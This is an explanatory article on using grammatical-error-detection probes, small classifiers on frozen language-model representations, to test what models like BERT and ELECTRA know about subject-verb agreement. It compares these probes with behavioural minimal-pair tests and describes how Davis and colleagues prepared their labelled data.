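# Grammatical-error-detection probes as a test of what language models know about syntax

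## Background on grammatical errors, language models and probes

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to words. A grammatical-error-detection probe is a small classifier that marks the ungrammatical words in a sentence, using only the numbers that a language model computes internally for each word. Researchers build these probes to find out how much syntax a model has learned. They use sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smile", where the verb should be "smiles" because its subject, "farmer", is singular.

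There are two ways to find out whether a language model registers this mistake. The first is a behavioural test, which uses only the model's output. It gives the model the opening words, "The farmer near the parents", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "smile" and "smiles" as the next word. The second is to train a classifier to decide from the model's internal numbers for the word "smile" whether the word is wrong. *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* (Davis, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) uses the second method and proposes it as a complement to the first.

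### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The BERT model, introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token has its own list of numbers, called a vector. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) gives a toy example with three numbers per word: (1, 2.5, 3) for "table", (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for "desk" and (2.1, −3, 4) for "dog". The model learns its vectors during training, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

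The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer consists of many units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. BERT is a transformer, a type of network that also has a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation for one token use the vectors of other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "smile" may therefore also carry information about "farmer".

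A token's representation, or hidden state, is the vector that a model computes for it at a given layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each representation is 768 numbers long. If each of the six words in the farmer sentence is a single token, the model computes 72 representations for them. Representations depend on context, so "smile" has one set in "The farmer near the parents smile" and another in "The farmers near the parents smile", where it is correct. A probe can work only if the two sets differ in some systematic way that also holds for other verbs and sentences.

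The weights in those weighted sums start out random. The smaller BERT has about 110 million adjustable numbers in all. During training, the network computes an output for an example, a procedure compares that output with the right answer, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. What the model ends up representing depends a good deal on what counts as the right answer, which differs among the models in this field.

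### Three ways to train a model

Autoregressive models such as GPT-2 predict each token from the tokens before it. If a training sentence reads "the children went outside to play", training raises the probability of "play" given the words before it. A token's representation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. This should not matter for the farmer sentence, since everything that makes "smile" wrong comes before it, but it does matter for other errors. In "The birth of new star", the words up to "new" could still continue as "new stars", so the missing "a" becomes apparent only at "star".

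Masked models predict hidden words from the context on both sides. BERT's training procedure randomly selects 15% of tokens as prediction targets. It replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues included the random and unchanged tokens because the mask marker never appears when people later use the model. As a result, about 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's training text are random replacements. Davis and colleagues point out that BERT and RoBERTa, a later masked model, therefore get a little training on words that do not belong.

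A third method makes this the whole task. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained two networks together. The first, the generator, is a small masked model. It receives a sentence with about 15% of its tokens hidden and fills each gap by sampling from its own predictions, which gives a plausible but often wrong sentence. The second network, the discriminator, receives the filled-in sentence and has to judge for every token whether it is the original or a replacement. Its verdict on the token at position *t* is

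D(*t*) = sigmoid(*w* · *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the token's representation in the final layer, *w* is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the generator happens to produce the original word, that word counts as original. After training, Clark and colleagues threw the generator away and kept the discriminator, which is the model people call ELECTRA. They were after efficiency: BERT learns from the hidden 15% of tokens, whereas the discriminator learns from all of them.

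ELECTRA's training task closely resembles error detection. Both tasks require a judgment on every word, with no hint about where the problem is, and the discriminator's final step is itself a small classifier on top of a representation. But the correct answers can differ. Suppose the generator hides "smiles" in "The farmer near the parents smiles" and fills the gap with "waits". ELECTRA should then answer "replaced", although the sentence is grammatical. If the generator had produced "smile", the word would be both replaced and ungrammatical. Smaller generators presumably make more of these grammatical errors, and Clark and colleagues got the best results with generators a quarter to a half the size of the discriminator, though they chose the size for other reasons. Davis and colleagues expected ELECTRA to do well because of how it was trained, and cite earlier work in which it beat BERT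 at error detection after further training on that task. A high probe score for ELECTRA is therefore weaker evidence about what word prediction teaches than the same score for BERT.

### Grammaticality, acceptability and minimal pairs

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language. It is acceptable if it seems good to speakers, which also depends on its meaning and how easy it is to process. The two usually go together, but *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) collects cases where they do not. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" breaks no rule of English (it has the structure of "Cats dogs chase love fish", with "that" left out after "cats"), yet hardly anyone would accept it. "More people have been to Russia than I have" gets high ratings in experiments, although it compares a number of people with nothing.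 Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly and infer it largely from acceptability judgements, so the labels "correct" and "error" in any dataset depend on someone's analysis.

A sentence's probability is also distinct from its grammaticality. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but was a very improbable string of words when he wrote it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show that GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". Text mentions one moon more often than several, and this difference in topic outweighs the difference in grammar.

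Researchers deal with this by comparing minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible, usually in a single word. Hu and colleagues define the pairs more exactly, requiring the ungrammatical sentence to be a likely botched attempt at the same message and one error away from the correct version. They cross "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges", which gives eight strings, three of them grammatical. Of the fifteen possible pairings of a grammatical string with an ungrammatical one, only seven are minimal pairs. "The moon emerge" belongs to two of these, one with "The moon emerges" and one with "The moons emerge", because changing either the verb or the noun repairs it. A task that marks individual words as wrong needs a convention for such cases.

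### Subject-verb agreement and the misleading noun

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches its subject in number, as in "the author laughs" and "the authors laugh". Applying the rule depends on sentence structure, because the subject need not stand next to the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the term agreement attractor for an intervening noun whose number is the opposite of the subject's, such as "cabinet" in this sentence.

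Attractors are useful because most ordinary sentences don't require any syntax to get agreement right. Linzen and colleagues trained simple networks on only the nouns before each verb in Wikipedia sentences, and these networks still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, their error rate rose to 40–46%. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" fails every time in such sentences. An error detector using this rule would accept "The farmer near the parents smile" and flag the correct version with "smiles".

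People make errors on these sentences too. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, describe the classic experiment, in which participants complete sentence openings and produce more wrong verbs after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet". *Not All Phrases Are Equally Attractive* recounts a related effect in reading. In a study by Wagers and colleagues, a plural "cabinets" made an ungrammatical plural verb seem more acceptable and the words after it quicker to read, but had no such effect in grammatical sentences. This evidence suggests that "The farmer near the parents smile" probably sounds less bad than "The farmer near the parent smile", although both break the same rule to the same degree. A detection probe has to give both verbs the same label, so its target is grammaticality, even where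 human acceptability judgments differ.

### Error detection and the ERRANT categories

Grammatical error detection (GED), the task of marking which words in a sentence are grammatically wrong, comes from language teaching. *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2022) traces useful tools for non-native writers back to the 2000s, when systems such as Criterion, from the testing company ETS, relied on hand-written rules. Later systems learned from learners' essays and exam answers that annotators had corrected. Detection is a part of correction, but it avoids one of correction's worst problems, that a mistake often has several good repairs. For example, a detection system can flag "kiss" in "I like kiss you" without choosing between "I like kissing you" and "I like to kiss you".

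Annotators working for language learners use "grammatical" loosely. They also mark spelling, punctuation and odd word choices, and some of their corrections depend on context or dialect ("dreamed" may become "dreamt" if the target is British English). Testing syntax therefore requires a way to pick out the relevant errors. The usual tool is ERRANT, which *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced to label errors automatically. It aligns a learner's sentence with the corrected version, extracts each edit, and applies about 50 rules to name the type of error. Each name combines the operation (replacing a word, adding a missing one or deleting an unnecessary one) with one of 25 categories, which are mostly parts of speech with some finer divisions.

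| Operation | Sentence with the error | Correction | ERRANT code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The train are a good option for long trips. | are → is | R:VERB:SVA |
| Missing | The birth of new star. | add "a" before "new" | M:DET |
| Unnecessary | He only can look at the TV in the night. | delete "the" before "TV" | U:DET |

The first two sentences come from Davis and colleagues. Bryant and colleagues use the third, which also contains other errors, to present the toolkit. In the codes, SVA stands for subject-verb agreement and DET for determiner, a word such as "a" or "the". Some combinations make no sense, which leaves 55 valid codes. Agreement errors exist only as replacements. This is convenient for probing, because a replacement error has a word in the sentence that can be labelled, while a missing word does not.

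ERRANT's categories depend on the error, its correction and the output of part-of-speech tagging software. "He are asleep now" and "He was asleep now" may both receive the correction "is", but the first counts as an agreement error and the second as a tense error. Five researchers each rated a sample of 200 automatic labels, and each judged at least 95% to be good or acceptable. Tagging or parsing mistakes usually caused the bad labels. For instance, a change from "ring" to "rings" can be labeled a noun error or an agreement error, depending on which part of speech the tagger assigns. A set of agreement errors selected by ERRANT will therefore contain a few mislabeled ones.

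Davis and colleagues break the task of detecting an agreement error into parts. In the farmer sentence, one has to find the verb ("smile"), find its subject ("farmer", ignoring "parents"), establish that the subject is singular and the verb plural, and notice that the two do not match. *Under the Hood* (2018) notes that a network that processes words in order must also keep the subject's number available until the verb arrives. Agreement therefore tests several syntactic abilities at once, but a failure does not reveal which part went wrong.

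### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's representations. To build a GED probe, a researcher runs sentences with known errors through a pretrained model and saves each token's representation at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the classifier to label each saved vector "correct" or "error" and tests it on sentences that were not in the training set. Davis and colleagues used linear probes, which can do little more than compare a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector with a threshold. A related tool, the sentence-level grammaticality probe, assigns one label to a whole sentence without locating the error.

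The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. The usual way to adapt a model like BERT is fine-tuning, which Devlin and colleagues describe as adjusting all of the model's parameters by training on the new task. Fine-tuning is sensible for building a good error detector, but it can't show what the model already represented, because the labelled errors could themselves have taught the model to tell correct verbs from incorrect ones. With a frozen model, the labels can shape only the probe. Keeping the probe small serves the same purpose, since a large one might learn to compute agreement from information about the individual words.

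Davis and colleagues list three ways their probe differs from earlier tests of agreement. It has to classify every token, with no indication that the verb is the word to check. It uses the representation of the word that is actually in the sentence, whereas some tests of masked models hide the verb and examine the prediction for the gap. It also assesses each sentence alone, without comparing it to the other half of the minimal pair. However, the probe needs labelled errors to learn from, unlike tests that compare the probabilities of "smile" and "smiles".

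## What tests of model output show about syntax, and what they leave open

Much of the evidence about syntax in language models comes from behavioural tests. Researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to two verb forms or two whole sentences, hide the verb and see which form the model predicts, or ask the model whether a sentence is correct.

### Comparing two forms of a verb

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues used the simplest version, which compares two verb forms after an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet". The model gets this item right if P(are) is larger than P(is), even if both probabilities are very low.

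The test sentences came from Wikipedia, and the two candidates were the singular and plural forms of the verb in the original sentence, such as "writes" and "write". The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory. When Linzen and colleagues trained it only to predict words, it chose the wrong form 6.78% of the time. When they trained the same type of network directly to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, the error rate was 0.83%. Size did not seem to be the problem, since a Google language model with about a billion parameters still had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone does not teach a network enough about agreement.

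Later studies, cited in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019), contradicted that conclusion by showing that ordinary language models could come very close to the directly trained networks. A low score on this test is evidence about a particular model, so the 2016 results did not show a limit on what word prediction can teach.

### Comparing whole sentences

Comparing verb forms works only if the error lies in a single word and everything that makes it wrong comes earlier. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give a case where this fails. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" needs something like a negation before it. The sentences differ in their first word, at which point nothing has gone wrong in either. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities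 of complete sentences. For an autoregressive model, the logarithm of a sentence's probability is a sum with one term per word:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from templates (Davis and colleagues later used the agreement pairs to test their probes). They also asked people online which sentence in a pair was more acceptable. The table compares the accuracy of an LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia with that of the human participants.

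| Construction | Grammatical example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs. | 94% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles. | 57% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile. | 56% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims. | 50% | 85% |
| Simple sentences with "ever" | No students have ever lived here. | 40% | 98% |

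Guessing would score 50%, so this LSTM had learned little about agreement beyond neighbouring words. Even on simple agreement, where it scored 94% overall, its accuracy ranged from 100% for "is" and "are" down to 60% for "swims", whereas a fully abstract rule would apply equally to all verbs.

The 40% for "ever" has a different explanation. Marvin and Linzen looked at the probabilities word by word and found signs that the LSTM did distinguish the two sentences at "ever". But the ungrammatical sentence was already more probable by then, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students", and the difference at "ever" was too small to reverse this. The model may therefore have had relevant knowledge that comparing whole-sentence probabilities didn't detect.

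*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the whole-sentence comparison to much more of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which cover 12 phenomena and use a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, because length and word choice also affect the probabilities. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs and individual people did so in 88.6%, but the results varied widely across phenomena. GPT-2 nearly matched people on subject-verb agreement (89.0% against 90.9%) and did slightly better than them on the agreement of words like "themselves" (99.6% against 97.5%). It did much worse on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of (70.6% against 84.9%).

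Templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues answer that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises BLiMP for low structural diversity. That objection is harder to answer, because a thousand pairs built on much the same pattern are far from a thousand independent tests of a rule.

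### Hiding the verb

BERT is a masked model and has no left-to-right probabilities to add up, so Goldberg adapted the verb comparison by giving it the complete sentence with the verb hidden. In "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", for instance, BERT is right if it scores "is" above "are". On Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors, it was right 96–97% of the time. Goldberg also used sentences in which random words of the same type replaced the content words, so that meaning could not help. The smaller BERT scored 83% on these and the larger one 80%. On Marvin and Linzen's sentences, the smaller model scored 85% across a prepositional phrase and 89% across an object relative clause.

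These numbers look far better than the LSTM's, but the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. BERT learned from more text and could use the words after the verb. Goldberg also had to discard many items, including 23,368 of the 152,300 pairs from Marvin and Linzen, in which one of the verb forms was not a single token in BERT's vocabulary. He excluded natural sentences where the tested verb was "is" or "are", because the words that follow can reveal whether the verb is singular or plural ("a doctor" in "My sister ___ a doctor" suggests a singular verb).

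A more basic limitation for error detection is that BERT never processes the wrong verb in this test. A high score means that BERT predicts "smiles" for the gap, but the test doesn't show how it represents "smile" when that verb is in the sentence.

### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this prompting method with measuring probabilities directly. For the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the direct method is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The prompting method is to ask the model whether each one is a good sentence of English, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer. A variant is to show the model both sentences and ask which is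 better.

They tested these methods on 735 sentence pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a similar collection, using three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. The direct method nearly always gave the highest accuracy. All the models that scored above chance when asked did better with both sentences shown together than with one at a time. Across all their experiments, which also covered word prediction and plausibility, the further a question was from predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the underlying probabilities.

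Hu and Levy conclude that when a model is asked whether a sentence is grammatical, a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. Answering also requires the separate skill of reporting on a sentence. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned all the same syntax and still have no way to answer the question.

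The study covers only three styles of question, without worked examples in the prompt, and all six models are now old. These limits don't affect its conclusion about method, but they might affect the size of the gap. Outsiders can often test a closed model only by asking it questions. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, for example, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its models. A probe requires even more access than probabilities do.

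### How meaning gets into a sentence's probability

Probability tests have their own problem, which the "ever" sentences already illustrate: a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. Hu and colleagues offer a theory of how the two influences combine, published in 2026 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They treat a sentence in a body of text as the result of someone having a message *m* and putting it into words, either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* then adds up every way in which it could have come about:

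P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. P(*m*) is the probability that someone expresses the message *m*, P(*g* | *m*) is the probability that they get the grammar right or wrong, and P(*s* | *m*, *g*) is the probability that the result is the exact string *s*. The theory assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so it counts "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages.

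The moon sentences show what follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people talk about one moon emerging 1,000 times for every time they talk about several. Suppose also that they get the verb's ending wrong once in a hundred sentences and never make a mistake in the noun. Each string then has only one possible source, and the formula gives these relative frequencies:

| String | Message | Calculation | Frequency |
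|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | One moon | 1,000 × 0.99 | 990 |
| The moon emerge | One moon | 1,000 × 0.01 | 10 |
| The moons emerge | Several moons | 1 × 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The moons emerges | Several moons | 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" comes out about ten times as frequent as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 also gives the ungrammatical string the higher probability, and if the theory is right, so would a model that had learned both the grammar and the facts about moons perfectly. For any given message, however, the correct verb is 99 times as frequent as the wrong one. Comparing the two verbs for the same message removes the message's influence and isolates the effect of the error.

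Hu and colleagues derive the same result more generally. If errors are rare, the log probability of a grammatical string is roughly log P(*m*). A string that is *d* errors away from the correct wording has a log probability of roughly

log P(*m*) + *d* · log(ε/*K*)

where ε is the chance of making an error and *K* is the number of different errors possible at each step. Subtracting one from the other removes log P(*m*). This works only if the two strings really do share a message. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" count as a minimal pair, but the ungrammatical string is much more likely to be a failed attempt at the message about one moon. Pairs that change the verb should therefore be safer tests than pairs that change the noun, since the ending of an English present-tense verb adds almost nothing to the message.

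### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and two comparable but smaller models for Chinese.

The theory implies that the two sentences in a minimal pair should have correlated log probabilities, because both contain the same log P(*m*). The correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. In both languages, the correlation was strong and positive, as predicted, and it generally fell as the distance in meaning grew. This support is fairly weak, because sentences that differ in only one word will have similar probabilities under almost any model, including one that has learned no grammar. The measure of distance in meaning is also approximate. It compares numerical summaries of the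 two sentences, whereas the theory requires comparing the good sentence with the nearest correct version of the bad one, which is hard to find automatically.

A second prediction is that, if plausibility cancels out within a pair, the drop in people's acceptability ratings from the good sentence to the bad one should correlate with the drop in log probability. The English test used 1,883 pairs from papers in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs based on a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some of the published pairs hardly match (one sets a sentence about bruised apples against "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence"), so Hu and colleagues kept only the three quarters of pairs that were closest in wording. The drops were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation was weaker for less closely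 matched pairs, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may vary too little in how well they match, or that the tool for measuring meaning may work less well in Chinese.

The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. A grammatical string outranks an ungrammatical one only if its message is not so much rarer that the difference outweighs the cost of the error. To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from each of five English datasets and measured separation with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Besides the raw log probability they tried four adjusted scores. One was the average log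 probability per word. Another, called SLOR, also corrects for how common each word is:

SLOR(*s*) = (1/*N*) · Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

Here *N* is the number of words (in practice, tokens). These two adjustments helped most, but no score had an AUC above 0.75 for either model. When the sentences were kept in pairs, the same models chose the grammatical one about 80% of the time.

The poor separation is not evidence that the models know grammar, because a model that knew none would also separate the sentences badly. That evidence has to come from the 80% on intact pairs. The theory removes a reason for thinking that the models don't know grammar, and that reason had become the central issue in a dispute.

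### The dispute over single sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models and 80 people whether individual sentences were correct. The models scored close to chance, tended to answer "yes", and often changed their answers when the question was repeated, while people were more accurate and mostly consistent. Hu, Levy and others then built minimal pairs from the same sentences and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences in each pair. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models scored at or near the maximum by this measure on most of the phenomena. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside each other, like "The nurse the doctor the patient thanked trained left", on which people also do little better than chance.

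Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this holds people and models to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, and they can tell that "The author laugh" is wrong without seeing "The author laughs". If a model needs the comparison, Leivada and colleagues count that as a difference from humans. They also argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another.

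The linguist Roni Katzir objects more generally that language models do not distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical. Linguists separate competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion, perhaps when tired or distracted. Mistakes are usually blamed on performance, but Katzir thinks models have no such gap, so a wrong answer means that the model's knowledge is wrong. Hu and Levy think the distinction applies naturally to models, with the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. They note that models can correct wrong answers when the prompt includes examples or when they reason before answering, which is hard to explain if they lacked the knowledge all along.

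Marvin and Linzen had already noted that no probability cut-off can perfectly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so all but a finite number must fall below any cut-off. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero will therefore outrank infinitely many grammatical ones. This rules out a perfect cut-off on raw probability in principle, but it does not explain a result of 60% on a set of short test sentences. The theory of Hu and colleagues offers an explanation, which is that the messages in such a set differ in probability by far more than a single error lowers the probability of a sentence.

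Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet their probabilities for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much. There may be little conflict between the two. With the invented moon numbers, a string drawn at random in proportion to its frequency would be grammatical 99% of the time, even though "The moon emerge" is more probable than "The moons emerge". Writing grammatically requires only that errors be rare for each message, so some ungrammatical sentences can still be more probable than some grammatical ones.

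The remaining disagreement is over what makes a comparison fair. Hu and colleagues hold that a test has to suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also warn that side factors can make a competent model fail. These are good reasons not to infer ignorance from a failed test, but they do not show that a model can do what people do. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) gives some support to Leivada and colleagues, who take the other side. It accepts that the probability of a single sentence must be adjusted before it can measure acceptability, but it also notes that yes-or-no verdicts on single sentences remain the norm in linguistics. Minimal pairs leave this kind of verdict untested, as Leivada and colleagues say, though they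 are wrong to expect a cut-off on probability. A model might still represent grammaticality in its hidden states, separately from how likely the message is, and its output probabilities would not reveal it.

### What a detection probe asks instead

A GED probe tests this possibility directly, without comparing each sentence to a correct version. If a single decision rule works on new sentences about moons, farmers and senators, then the representations contain a signal of error that is detectable across topics. This would not fully answer Leivada and colleagues, because the rule comes from labelled examples that the researcher supplied. It would show that a classifier can use the information in the representations, but not that the model itself can judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

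The probe also has to locate the error, and a single probability for the whole sentence doesn't show where it is. Low probability for an individual word isn't a reliable sign of an error either. In "Cordelia went to the store", an example from Hu and colleagues, "Cordelia" is far less likely than "He" would have been, but it is not an error. A probe has to mark "Cordelia" as correct and still mark "smile" as an error in the sentence about the farmer.

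Finally, Davis and colleagues ask whether the information is present in the representation of the word itself. Output probabilities come at the end of the computation and combine everything that affects the prediction. In the "ever" sentences, a grammatical difference was apparently present but was lost in the combined probability. Researchers can use a probe to test for such a difference at the word itself, one layer at a time.

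Probes must be trained on labelled data, and Warstadt and colleagues preferred minimal pairs because a classifier may learn the grammar from its labels. Using a small probe on a frozen model reduces this risk but does not remove it. A probe could also score well by detecting how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical, since the models in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) all assign higher probability, on average, to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical counterparts.

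## Choosing the error and preparing the labelled sentences

A researcher building a GED probe first has to choose which errors it should flag. The labelled sentences can include every kind of mistake that annotators mark, or only one kind, such as wrong subject-verb agreement. A good score is evidence about a particular rule if all the errors break that rule, but with mixed errors it is evidence only that the representations separate mistakes in general from correct words.

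A set that mixes error types gives almost no information about agreement, because agreement errors are rare. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) reports how often each type of correction occurs in several collections of learner writing. In one collection, punctuation accounted for 17% of the corrections, determiners for 11%, prepositions for 10% and agreement for 2%. A probe that missed every agreement error but caught all the others would still have found 98% of the errors.

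Some errors are also much easier to detect than others. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) trained GED probes on translation models, using separate datasets for wrong articles, wrong prepositions and wrong noun number. On English sentences, probes of the first layer scored about 0.7 out of 1 for articles and nearly 0 for noun number, so a single score for a mixture of the two would not have shown how well the probes detected either.

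The disadvantage of a single error type is that few sentences contain it.

### From corrected essays to 1,936 training sentences

Davis and colleagues chose agreement errors and collected them from two kinds of text. The first is writing by learners of English. Write & Improve is a website where learners around the world submit letters, stories and essays, and annotators have corrected some of them. Its public training set has about 34,000 sentences. The First Certificate in English corpus (FCE) consists of answers to exam questions, and its training set has about 28,000 sentences. Davis and colleagues also list LOCNESS, a collection of essays by British and American undergraduates. It was too small for Bryant and colleagues to create a training set, so it could contribute only to the validation data. The probes trained on essays therefore learned entirely from non-native writers.

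These corpora store each correction as a separate entry, with the position of the words to change, the ERRANT code and the new wording, so a researcher can apply some corrections and not others. Suppose a learner wrote "The trains in my city is often late, so peoples go by the bus". Davis and colleagues would change "peoples" to "people" and delete the last "the", but leave the agreement error, "is". They could then label every other word "correct". Without this step, "peoples" would be labelled "correct" even though it is wrong. If no agreement error is left after the other corrections, they discard the sentence.

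This procedure left 1,936 sentences, about 3% of the original number, with 626 from the FCE and 1,310 from Write & Improve. It also left 142 sentences for validation, which means checking the probe during training to decide when to stop.

The second source is Wikipedia. In *The WikEd Error Corpus*, Grundkiewicz and Junczys-Dowmunt collected edited sentences from the site's revision histories, where the versions before and after an edit can serve as an error and its correction. Davis and colleagues used a cleaned version with about 29 million sentences, which the same filter reduced to about 233,000. From these they drew five training samples of 1,936 sentences each, the same size as the learner set, so differences between probes trained on essays and probes trained on Wikipedia cannot be due to the amount of data. Comparing the five samples also shows how much a score depends on which sentences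 are in the training set. There was only enough learner writing for one set, so there is no such estimate for its scores.

Every training sentence contains an error, but training a probe also requires examples of correct verbs. These presumably come from the rest of each sentence, since the sentences average 24 to 27 words with only about one error each.

### From minimal pairs to labelled words

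Davis and colleagues tested on Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences. They entered the two sentences of each minimal pair separately. In "The farmer near the parents smiles.", every word gets the label "correct". In "The farmer near the parents smile.", the verb gets the label "error" and every other word gets "correct". The only other changes were to capitalise the first word and add a full stop where one was missing.

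This makes the task harder than choosing between the two sentences, where comparing their probabilities always selects one. A probe can flag both verbs, which finds the error but also wrongly flags the correct verb, or it can flag neither.

The same conversion works for other sets of minimal pairs if one word is clearly the error. It works less well for "Most students have ever lived here". The word that differs from the grammatical version is "most", but "ever" could equally be labelled the error.

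The agreement sentences cover eight main constructions. Most of them include a distractor, a second noun that the verb might wrongly agree with.

| Construction | Example (correct / wrong verb) | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs / laugh. | None |
| Inside a reported clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles / smile. | bankers |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile. | parents |
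| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile / smiles. | skater |
| Two verbs, close together | The senator smiles and laughs / laugh. | None |
| Two verbs, far apart | The manager writes in a journal […] and likes / like to watch television shows. | None |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim. | parents |
| Within an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims. | farmer |

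The noun that a relative clause describes is the subject of the clause's verb in a subject relative clause ("the officers that love the skater") and its object in an object relative clause ("the farmer that the parents love"). Some of the sentences with object relative clauses leave out "that", and some are about things instead of people. "The movies the security guard likes are good" is an example of both.

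Marvin and Linzen included all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns:

- The farmer near the parent smiles.
- The farmer near the parents smiles.
- The farmers near the parent smile.
- The farmers near the parents smile.

A probe that relied on the nearest noun would be right about both versions of the first and last sentences and wrong about both versions of the middle two. It would find half of the errors, and half of its flags would be false alarms. The combinations in which the nouns match can reveal other shortcuts, such as expecting a plural verb whenever a sentence has two nouns, or preferring singular verbs because they are more common.

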